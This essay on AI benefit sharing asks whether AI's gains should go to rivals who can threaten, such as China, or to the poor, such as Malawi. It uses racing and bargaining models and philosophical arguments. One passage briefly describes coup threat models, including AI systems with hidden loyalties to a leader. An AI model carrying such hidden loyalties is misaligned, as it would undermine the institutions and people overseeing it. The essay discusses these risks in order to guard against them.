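# Sharing AI's gains with those who can threaten or with those in need

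## What AI benefit sharing is and who might receive it

AI benefit sharing is any deliberate effort to spread the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence beyond the people who would get them by default. Much of the argument about it is over who should receive those gains. Suppose the United States government has raised $10 billion from its AI companies and plans to spend it abroad. It can offer the money to China, a rival with its own programme at the frontier of the technology, in return for restraint. Or it can give the money to Malawi, one of the poorest countries in the world, which has no such programme. The sum comes to about $450 for each of Malawi's roughly 22 million people, most of a year's average income, but about $7 for each of China's 1.4 billion. Need alone would favour Malawi. The case for offering the money to China is that China, unlike Malawi, can race the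 United States to build dangerous systems, and an accident in such a race could hurt Malawians too.

Who should receive AI's gains depends on the reason for sharing them. If the aim is stability, gains should go where they prevent racing, sabotage, coups or revolt. If it is fairness, they should go to the people with the strongest moral claim, above all the worst off, meaning those with the lowest incomes or the most serious unmet basic needs. The worst off are individuals, not states, so a destitute person in a middle-income country counts for as much as one in Malawi.

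Companies and foundations have started to face a version of this choice. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, reported in October that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would pay returns directly to people. The companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries. A month earlier, the Gates Foundation had chosen by need. It pledged $1 billion over two years for AI work on local languages, health, education and small farms, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*.

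### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest survey of the subject. It defines international benefit sharing as efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits, whether income or wider gains to society. The spread of AI through ordinary markets does not count. A Malawian student who uses a free chatbot gains from AI, but this is benefit sharing only if someone set the price, or paid it, to give other countries wider or faster access.

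The definition also leaves the motive for sharing open, while other writers would specify one. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". If fairness is part of the meaning, a payment to a rival counts as benefit sharing only if it is fair, which prejudges the dispute between the two rationales. The neutral definition is therefore better for comparing them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distrust both words in the phrase because "sharing" can disguise dependency and talk of "benefits" ignores the extraction that produced the profits.

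Dennis and colleagues sort what a state or company could share into stages of production, from AI's inputs to its profits.

Development resources are the inputs used to build AI, namely computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Several states could pool computing power, as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. Each input is of little use without the others, so a country that receives donated chips but has no engineers gains very little. Even when a country has all the inputs, local AI developers benefit first and everyone else later.

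People can get access to finished systems through an ordinary application or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. The owner can also release open weights, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can download and run it. The owner of an API can watch what users do and cut them off, but nobody can recall published weights. Access also depends on price. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in low-income countries.

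Money is the most flexible of the three, since recipients can spend it on computer chips or food, and it has the best chance of reaching very poor people directly. It also raises the hardest questions about delivery, because outsiders who pay individuals are deciding how to allocate resources inside someone else's country, but if they pay the government instead, they may never learn where the money went.

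Dennis and colleagues leave open the formula for dividing the benefits, which could give states equal shares, shares by population, or larger shares if they are among the least developed. Splitting the $10 billion equally among the 193 members of the United Nations would give China and Malawi about $52 million each. Splitting it by population would give China about $1.7 billion and Malawi about $27 million. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites World Bank figures showing that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If only those people were eligible, each would get about $12. At one time or another, people have called each of these rules fair for dividing some good.

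### What the givers want

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Inclusive growth means raising incomes in low- and middle-income countries and supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI. Technological self-determination means a country's capacity to build, adopt and regulate technology according to its own priorities, without depending on systems controlled by a foreign power. The geopolitical motive is more varied and includes rewarding allies, winning markets from a competitor, sharing defensive tools such as protection against cyberattacks, and making access conditional on safety standards.

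Benefit sharing can also aim to slow an AI race, in which developers or states accept more risk to reach powerful AI first. They are usually racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, more cheaply than people at any level of skill. A state that expects a good share of the proceeds whoever wins has less reason to take risks to win. In some models of racing, though, sharing the technology itself can make matters worse by bringing the laggard within reach of the lead.

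Pairing growth with the fairness rationale and geopolitics with the stability rationale is only partly right. Market share for American firms, for example, has no obvious benefit for stability. Dennis and colleagues discuss displaced workers under a heading they describe as altruistic, but one of their worries is polarisation and backlash, which is a concern about stability. Self-determination is the oddest fit, because people usually argue for it as a matter of justice between countries, but it works by giving recipients capacities that they could turn against the giver.

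In a footnote, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for governing AI, draws a simpler contrast between the moral argument that everyone should benefit from so powerful a technology and the observation that many international agreements look more like deals. One example is the Nagoya Protocol, in which poorer countries offer access to genetic resources and expect a share of the benefits in return. Having something to trade has not guaranteed a share, though. According to Wiaterek and Snoeij, countries that supply genetic material for health research usually do not get the resulting products.

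Motives also change what counts as a defect. Imagine that a poor country's hospitals and tax office come to run on an American model through an API. Dennis and colleagues warn that the state controlling the model could then threaten to withdraw it unless the recipient adopts some policy. To anyone who wanted self-determination, this ruins the scheme. To someone with geopolitical aims it may be the attraction, and Dennis and colleagues remark on exactly this tension. The same goes for chips with built-in monitoring, which reassure the giver about misuse and limit what the recipient can do on its own. (An off switch may also be the only thing that makes a nervous government willing to share with a rival at all, so it is not simply a tool of bullies.)

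### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Power sharing changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Monitored access to last year's model, which the giver can switch off, is a benefit, while unmonitored access to the strongest model is power. Dennis and colleagues suggest that "sharing governance" could be another form of benefit sharing. By this test, an advisory seat is a benefit, but a veto over how the owner deploys its strongest model is power. The line is blurry, because a recipient can buy chips and soldiers with a large enough payment that nobody can take back. It also depends on who the recipient is. The weights of a frontier model would alter China's position relative to the United States far more than Malawi's, since Malawi has few data centres to run them in.

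This distinction matters for the opening example because $10 billion is less than a thousandth of China's yearly output. No government would give up a frontier AI programme for that. China might refuse even a hundred times as much if it feared that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower all others and break its promises with few consequences. Payments from such a country would last only as long as its goodwill. So a rival asked for a serious sacrifice is likely to want the thing the giver least wants to hand over, which is power it could still use after the promise was broken.

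What a rival can demand depends on its outside option and its leverage. An actor's outside option is what it can expect to get if no deal is made. Its leverage is any means it has of making others worse off, by acting or by withholding cooperation. According to Forethought, if the United States tried to build AGI alone, other countries could exert leverage by refusing to supply chip-making equipment, closing their markets, starting a rival programme or, at the extreme, attacking data centres. Votes and labour are also forms of leverage, and using them need not be sinister.

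A toy calculation shows the difference between the two ideas. Two states can produce gains worth 100 if they cooperate. Without a deal, the leader gets 60 and the laggard 10, so a deal adds 30. If they split that 30 equally, the leader ends up with 75 and the laggard with 25. If the laggard could sabotage the leader's data centres when talks fail, without losing anything itself, the leader would get only 30 without a deal and the laggard would still get 10. A deal would then add 60, and splitting that equally would leave the leader with 60 and the laggard with 40. The extra 15 is the laggard's threat advantage, the additional share an actor can extract because it can hurt the others more than they can hurt it.

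Need affects this calculation only perversely, by lowering the laggard's share. If the laggard cannot commit sabotage and is poorer, so that it gets nothing without a deal, its share falls from 25 to 20.

### Who might receive

Possible recipients differ in whether they can threaten and whether they are in need. "Threaten" here covers every kind of leverage, including refusing to sell.

| | In need | Not in need |
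|---|---|---|
| **Able to threaten** | India, through its market; North Korea, through its weapons | China, through its own AI programme; the Netherlands, through chip-making machines |
| **Not able to threaten** | Malawi | Monaco |

The Netherlands is included because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. India has tens of millions of very poor people, but Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that it is also OpenAI's second-largest market, which might let it ask for AI sharing on its own terms. Malawi's position is typical of poor countries. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* notes that high public debt leaves governments across much of the developing world little room for costly AI programmes, so they cannot credibly threaten to build a rival programme.

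Neither rationale gives an urgent case for sharing with Monaco. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would disagree slightly, since they hold that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they accept that the argument from basic needs no longer applies once people's needs are met. Both rationales favour sharing with India and North Korea. Forethought similarly gives both kinds of reason for sharing with countries outside its proposed AGI project: they should gain from the arrangement so that they do not steal models, race or cut corners on safety, and this is "also fairer". The rationales conflict only in the other two cells, because a dollar given to China or the Netherlands, which the stability rationale favours, cannot also go to Malawi, which the fairness rationale favours.

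The threat and need rationales both support sharing AI's gains with North Korea, but they favour different recipients there, because the government controls the weapons while the population is in need. Paying the government might encourage restraint, but it might equally fund missiles. Food and medicine that reached the population could leave the government with no reason to restrain itself. The gap between government and population is narrower in India, which has an elected government, but cheap access to a frontier model would still reach software developers in Bangalore well before it reached a landless labourer.

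A country's place in the grid can also change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares AI misuse in poor countries to biosafety failures there, which can endanger rich countries as well. A state with weak controls can do harm without intending to. That gives other countries a reason to help it, but it gives the state little bargaining power unless its government can credibly offer, or refuse, to fix the problem.

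People inside a country can threaten too. Soldiers can back a coup or refuse to join one. Officials can stall a programme, and company insiders with access to a model's weights can leak them or use them to help a faction. Voters can tax AI companies or close them down, which is one reason to be unsure why companies make giving pledges. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote the AI critic Gary Marcus accusing Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control".

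Workers can strike for a larger share of profits. At the South Korean electronics company Samsung, a union demanded more of the chip division's profit, according to Chandran and Popko's *Who corners AI profits?* (2026). Some employees got bonuses of about US$400,000, and unions in other industries then demanded large profit-sharing bonuses and protection against AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The pay gap between Samsung's chip workers and device workers was a hundredfold, according to South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026). It is hard to say how much of that gap reflects the chip workers' power to stop production and how much reflects the size of their division's profits, but they are unlikely to have needed a hundred times as much money.

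## The case for sharing with those who can threaten

People who defend sharing AI's gains with the powerful can admit that the recipients do not need the money, because their argument rests on what could happen to everyone else if the powerful got nothing. If a race to build AI, or a war over it, could ruin every country on earth, then preventing it comes before dividing the gains, since ruin would leave nothing to divide. On this view, China should get the $10 billion from the opening example ahead of Malawi, even though Chinese people do not deserve it more.

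Defenders can add that the poor have the most to lose from any failure short of extinction, in which everyone loses everything. A war that cut off trade in food and fertiliser would be far worse for a family with no savings than for a wealthy one. The poor would also lose whatever medicines and growth AI might have brought them, which matter more to someone living on $3 a day than to someone comfortable. So a person who cared only about the worst off could still want to share AI's gains with China first, provided that doing so lowered the risk.

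This kind of sharing is a trade. A government that leads in AI could compensate other countries for joining a coalition with common safety rules. It could also share gains to protect its lead, so that it had time to slow down and test its systems. It might offer AI tools for defence to a rival that agreed to halt its most dangerous projects and promised not to steal models. It might offer Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, money and military protection in return for a steady supply. The Marshall Plan is a precedent of sorts, since American aid after the Second World War rebuilt Western Europe and also gave the United States allies and markets.

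The philosopher William MacAskill applies this reasoning to rivals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He argues that if the United States credibly promised to share the benefits of AGI and to respect other countries' sovereignty afterwards, those countries would feel less need to race. China might even let the United States go alone through the period when AI rapidly improves itself. For that, China would need a believable promise to share power as well as benefits, and some way to check compliance, such as tracking chips and researchers. MacAskill thinks the United States should want this too, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie.

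Those two options give the United States the same share on average. The sure share is better only if the last fifth is worth less to the United States than the rest. That is plausible for wealth, since an extremely rich country gains little from getting richer. It is less plausible for power, because a country with 80% of the world's military strength may still have to worry about the country with the other 20%.

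### A worked bargain

An invented example shows how large a payment might have to be. A leader and a rival stand to gain 100 between them from advanced AI. If they race, there is a 10% chance that the race destroys everything. If it does not, the rival wins with probability 0.3 and the leader with probability 0.7, and the winner takes all 100. Racing costs each side 5. Their outside options are:

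- Rival: 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 22
- Leader: 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 58

Together, the leader and the rival can expect 80 from racing and 100 from not racing. Half of the difference is expected destruction, and the other half is wasted effort. If the leader develops AI alone and pays the rival anything between 22 and 42, both do better than they would by racing. Splitting the gain of 20 evenly gives the rival 32 and the leader 68.

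A third state that can neither win the race nor disrupt it has an outside option of 0, so nobody needs to offer it anything. It still gains from the deal, which removes a 10% chance of its destruction and requires nothing from it. It may also gain through aid. Suppose the leader would give 10 to poor countries if it ended up with the technology. Under a race, that promise has an expected value of 6.3, because the leader wins without disaster only 63% of the time. Under the deal, it is worth the full 10 if the leader still keeps it after paying the rival.

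So far the example has counted ruin only as the loss of the prize, which greatly understates the harm. If each side also values what it already has at 100 and would lose that too, both outside options fall by 10, to 12 and 48. The range of acceptable payments widens to between 12 and 52, but an even split of the gains from a deal still gives the rival 32. A worse disaster makes a deal more valuable without changing how the prize is divided, as long as both sides fear it equally. If only the leader feared the extra loss, the rival's share would rise to 37. A rival therefore does better by seeming not to fear ruin, which is one reason to worry that payment invites more threats.

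The example also assumes that both sides keep their word. If payment is due after the leader has built AGI, the leader may by then be strong enough to refuse. If the leader pays beforehand, the rival can take the money and keep racing.

### Why the loser's share matters

A state might deploy AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains this with a model of two identical players, each able to deploy first. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the second mover gets a share S and the first mover gets the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

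- First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player that is sure its rival will deploy compares these two lines. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels. The player goes first whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.8, the prize is 50, each player loses 200 in a catastrophe, deployment costs 10 and the loser gets nothing. Going first is then worth −10 and going second is worth −40. If both held back they would get 0, but neither trusts the other to do so, so each would rather go first and lose 10 than go second and lose 40. Tan calls the range of prizes that produces this outcome the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 12.5, where players start to rush, to 62.5, where deployment becomes worth the risk to whoever goes first. A larger catastrophe widens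 the region by raising its upper limit without changing the lower one.

Sharing the prize changes the comparison. If the loser were sure of at least 37.5% of the 50, going first would no longer pay. With an even split it would never pay, whatever the size of the prize, because the second mover would get the same share without the cost of deploying. Tan also calculates the share that would make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them taken together:

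S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

The share here is 44%. It rises with the damage a catastrophe would cause but never exceeds one half. Tan suggests delivering it through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share extremely large profits from AI.

The cancellation depends on each player treating the other's deployment as inevitable. If holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan accepts this for the period before a race begins, citing a model from the research organisation RAND in which a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between safety and racing, where catastrophe can be worse for a state than losing to its rival. Above a certain level of risk, a state's best response is to pause, and nobody has to pay it to do so. The case for buying restraint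 is therefore strongest when a race is already under way and each side expects the other to deploy regardless.

Tan's players also share one estimate of the risk, but real competitors may disagree about it. Suppose each believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Even with an equal split, going first is worth −30 and going second −42.5, so both still rush. A larger share for the loser removes the fear of missing out, but not the belief that the rival's system is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

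A more awkward problem is that the loser receives its share only after the race is won. Tan assumes the race is nearly winner-takes-all because the winner would dominate its rival in every domain. Such a winner could refuse to share, and the equations include nothing that would prevent this.

### Paying in knowledge

One way around this is for the leader to compensate the laggard as it goes along. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader does so by sharing technology. In each period, the leader and the laggard each decide whether to do AI research. Research costs money, may produce a useful discovery and may cause an accident that harms both sides. Any discovery might be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the contest with lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.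 Nobody knows how far away that breakthrough is.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting.

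Whether the pact holds can depend on the gap between leader and laggard, which Stafford and Trager measure in discoveries. In their main worked case, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of catching up. A leader that is three or more ahead would rather stop sharing, because it no longer fears the laggard. Both keep the pact only when the gap is exactly two. In other cases, the pact holds over a wider range of gaps. If AI's everyday benefits are small enough, a laggard that is far behind drops out of the race even if the leader shares nothing. If those benefits are too large, the pact fails whatever the gap.

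Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, with everything else the same, the leader refused to share at any gap. It had less to fear from a race, so it had less reason to share. Because the pact depends on this fear, the leader would stop sharing with a laggard that no longer threatened it.

This also explains why money can fail where knowledge succeeds. A laggard can pocket a lump sum and go on racing. Regular payments look safer, but the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard sits idle. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard can see this coming and will start racing before it happens. The leader can see that too, so the deal unravels from the end backwards and may never begin. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be dangerous.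 It is power sharing, and the recipient's power is what enforces the agreement. (Stafford and Trager also find cases in which cash works and knowledge does not, so this is no general verdict against money.)

The pact promises the laggard nothing after the breakthrough, so the winner has no promise to break. This works only because the laggard agrees to lose, accepting a stream of second-best technology and leaving the breakthrough to the leader. A middling power might accept that, but it is harder to imagine China doing so if its government believed that losing meant permanent subordination.

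Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. They added guarantees of civilian help after other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries have been capable of developing nuclear weapons, and nine have them. It is uncertain how much of this gap the bargain explains. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian help makes countries more likely to seek weapons, but also that joining the treaty makes them less likely to start a weapons programme.

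Stafford and Trager's model has two players, who can neither fight nor sabotage each other, and it leaves out everyone else's welfare. They point out that a pact could hurt outsiders if it delayed very useful technology, or do too little for them if the technology ought not to be built at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that restraint between two countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that this time runs out faster when the countries are more alike. Keeping the laggard close, which enforces Stafford and Trager's pact, may therefore also make the pact end sooner, though cheaper monitoring would help.

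### How much of the race is about the prize

Sharing the prize can calm a race only to the extent that the prize drives it. Gan (2026) tries to measure that extent for companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that go faster leave less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab wipes out the others' stakes too.

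The labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest. The labs are also competing for a commercial prize, which Gan assumes is worth half the industry's final value. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to any one rival, by 2.5.

In the main scenario the racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Gan then removes the two forces separately:

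| Risk of catastrophe | Speed helps win the prize | Speed does not affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each lab counts all the danger it adds** | 33% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from making both changes. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to anything it can gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

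Gan proposes a common limit on research and the immediate publication of every lab's findings, rather than prize sharing. But one of the paper's checks cuts the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, while a head start counts for as much as before. The labs then reduce capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Three labs could bring this about by agreeing to divide half the prize equally, whoever won. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not change the prize or the pace of research, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

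These percentages are less trustworthy than their direction. Gan did not observe how strongly the prize rewards speed, but set that strength at whatever level makes the labs spend half their computing power on capability research. This method attributes to the contest everything the other forces cannot explain. The 75% risk is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25% instead, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%, and if it is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates of the risk at 5% to 10%, although those researchers were not asked to imagine development at full speed.

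Governments also differ from companies, because labs compete for profits, which are easy to divide, while states may be competing for control. There is still some reason to think that a similar pattern holds between states. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. However, this finding is about how decisive a lead is, and paying the loser does not make a lead less decisive.

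### Sabotage, coups and revolt

A state can be dangerous without any hope of winning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that could undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival such as Russia or China might then rationally attack American data centres before the system was finished, hoping to keep the war small. Suppose such a state expects to lose 20 units of value, through reduced security, if the project is finished, but only 5 if it attacks and stops the project. It will attack unless somebody gives it at least 15 units to leave the project alone. If it expected to lose nothing from the project, a threat to attack would be a bluff and nobody would need to give it anything.

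The states to pay, then, are those that can reach the data centres with missiles or malware and have a reason to do so. A good cyberattack is hard to trace, so the payer may never find out whether the recipient has kept to the deal. The recipient cannot be sure that the payer has no second data centre under a mountain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the threat of sabotage could hold AI back permanently, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. A state that expects to lose its power to sabotage has a reason to use it early, or to insist on payment while it still can.

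To prevent a coup, a government would share gains with people at home. Governments have often tried to keep the army content, since a plotter needs soldiers. AI may change whom they need to keep content. The Forethought essay describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with sole access to AI that is good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. In each case, the threat comes from the few people who build or control the systems, and ordinary soldiers lose the leverage they had from being able to refuse orders.

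Paying off those few would be extremely expensive. Suppose an insider has a one-in-four chance of seizing all 100 of the gains and would lose 20 if the attempt failed. The attempt is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20 = 10, so keeping the insider loyal costs 10, and keeping ten such people loyal would take the entire 100. Payment might keep a disgruntled engineer from leaking a model, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to rule. Safeguards are much cheaper. If they cut the chance of success to one in ten, the attempt is worth −8 and the insider needs no payment. Most of Forethought's suggestions are safeguards of this kind, including AI that refuses to help with a coup, limits on what even senior executives can access, and military AI from several suppliers.

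A deal that gives a foreign rival a share of the gains in return for stopping can also undermine the stability it is meant to secure. It leaves one project with no competitor, and Forethought warns that plans built around a single leader could produce a single, extremely powerful entity. The deal reduces the threat from abroad but makes the remaining project more tempting to seize at home.

Revolt is the threat that gives a government reason to share with ordinary people, because it requires large numbers. But a government has most reason to pay people who can organise, strike or fill the streets of the capital, and they are often not the poorest. Ministers may fear laid-off accountants concentrated in a city more than landless labourers scattered across the country. However, a government rarely knows in advance who will rebel, so it may have to pay nearly everyone. A broad cash payment could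 then help keep the country stable and also reach many of the poor.

Payments cannot make people accept the system that pays them. Germany under Bismarck introduced health insurance for workers in 1883, partly to draw them away from the socialists, but in 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party. People who have lost their work to AI may want a say in how others use it, or the status that came with a job, and a monthly transfer provides neither. They may also suspect that the transfers will stop once the unrest ends, or once the government no longer needs their labour or their consent.

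### Rivals who want security or status

All this bargaining assumes that enough money can make up for losing. Katzke and Futerman instead treat states as concerned above all with survival. If that is right, the rival in the worked example cares about whether it has to live in a world the leader controls, as well as about its share of the 100.

For a rough estimate using the example, let C be the rival's loss from being dominated by the leader. A race leaves the rival dominated 63% of the time, while a deal in which the leader builds AGI alone and pays cash leaves it dominated for certain. The smallest payment the rival will accept therefore rises from 22 to 22 + 0.37C. The leader will pay at most 42. If C is 40, the rival needs about 37 and a deal is still possible, but once C passes about 54, no cash payment works. A government that expected domination to end its regime would surely put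 C higher than that, so the objection is correct for great powers that believe the winner will take control.

They may be wrong to believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first country to build AGI might not come to dominate the others, who could sabotage its project or catch up. The winner might also lose control of its own AI. In their final comparison, each side gets 5 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. (They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.) On those payoffs, neither side wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back, so each needs a way to check on the other rather than a bribe. This is a problem for the case for payment as well as the case for racing, because the worse the shared danger is, the less anyone should have to be paid to avoid it.

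Where the fear of domination is real, the leader can offer security instead of money. It could share early-warning systems and defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, or accept inspections that show it is not building certain weapons. In the example, if C is 60, a cash deal would need at least 44, which is more than the leader will pay. The rival would accept an agreement that ruled out domination altogether with no cash, but the leader would have to give up its supremacy. Some defences create new risks, since a missile shield that protects one country weakens another's ability to deter attack.

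An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes an ambitious version of this idea, in which the United States and China would create a joint AI lab and make it the best in the world. If the two countries merely promised to share their best models, either could secretly build a better one and hand over an inferior version. As long as the joint lab stayed at the frontier, both countries would know that they were there too. But the plan works only if the lab stays ahead of anything either government builds elsewhere, so each country would still need a way to check what the other was building.

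Status is harder to share than security because only one country can be first. A government that wants recognition as an equal may feel insulted by a seat on a committee that decides nothing. A joint lab would give China equal standing, but this would require the United States to give up the lead that many Americans want to race for.

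## The case for sharing with those in need

Deals between rivals might make Malawi safer, but the only money it would get is what the winner chose to give away. People who want AI's gains to go to those in need think that what someone should receive depends on what they lack or what others owe them, rather than on their bargaining power, so people who can't threaten anyone still have a claim.

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people live on less than $3 a day. (The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts the number at 826 million.) That is one person in ten, a share that has not fallen since 2019. More than half of these people live in nine economies. Nearly half of humanity lives on less than $8.30 a day. Foreign aid grants for reducing poverty fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, to $19.1 billion. The $10 billion in the opening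 example would have raised that total by half.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

Poverty on this scale is a reason to give, but a claim by the poor on AI's profits in particular needs a further argument. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, offer five arguments that everyone has such a claim. They open with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century while other surgeons' patients died in difficult births. Volvo did the opposite in 1959, when it let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want everyone to benefit "materially", which is a demanding standard because a free chatbot doesn't help people who can't access it.

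The most familiar argument starts from human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of science, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a more modest right to basic goods such as food, shelter, health care and schooling. People who lack a technology have a claim to it if it is necessary for these goods or is the best available way to provide them. This argument supports sharing only with people in severe need, and only until they have the basics. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that hardly anyone yet needs AI in particular to secure a basic right. A village without clean water, for example, has a stronger claim to a well than to AI. This limitation matters less if AI companies share money, which the village could spend on a well.

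It is less clear who has to pay. Some philosophers hold that the duty falls first on a person's own state and, if that state fails to meet it, passes to richer countries or anyone else able to help. Others hold that everyone has the duty directly but may choose how to carry it out. On both views, AI companies end up with some responsibility because they have the means to help. Neither view sets an amount, though, so a company could fund a few clinics and claim to have met its duty.

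The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, sets no upper limit on how much good it requires. Act consequentialists believe that everyone must always bring about the best outcome they can, which would make it wrong to hoard a useful technology. Since many philosophers find that theory far too demanding, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also offer a weaker principle, that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice should do it. This principle favours whoever would gain most from help. They concede that building frontier AI is very expensive, but reply that the cost is small relative to the good it could do. By that reasoning, losing a leg to save a thousand strangers would also be a small sacrifice, and few people would agree that it is. A better reply is that the cost of building a model is separate from the cost of sharing it, since serving another user once the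 model exists takes only some computing time.

The third argument is about luck. A child in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians, who think it unfair for anyone to be worse off through no fault of their own, conclude that fortunate people should help to close such gaps. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that unequal access to major technologies has helped to sustain them. The argument gives the strongest claims to people born in poor places, but it also gives someone born in Portugal a weak claim against someone born in Norway. It applies for as long as unchosen inequality exists. The argument is most vulnerable where it moves from unfairness to duty, because a follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick can agree that bad luck is regrettable and still deny that people who did not cause it have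 a duty to remedy it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that defenders may simply have to stand by their view here, which will not persuade a libertarian.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that AI developers are indebted to what they call the "tree of knowledge". AI rests on centuries of mathematics and science, on public universities and power grids, and on an enormous amount of text that other people wrote. Nozick argued that someone who passively receives a benefit usually has no obligation to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies are not passive, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. The companies should therefore give something back to everyone who sustains these shared resources, including miners, teachers and taxpayers.

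But contributors need not be poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that it is hard to show that small children, or farmers and fishers in remote places, have contributed to modern AI. They reply that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. However, contributions can be traced roughly, and doing so would not favour Malawi, because people in rich countries probably wrote most of the text that models learn from, and people who are offline wrote almost none of it.

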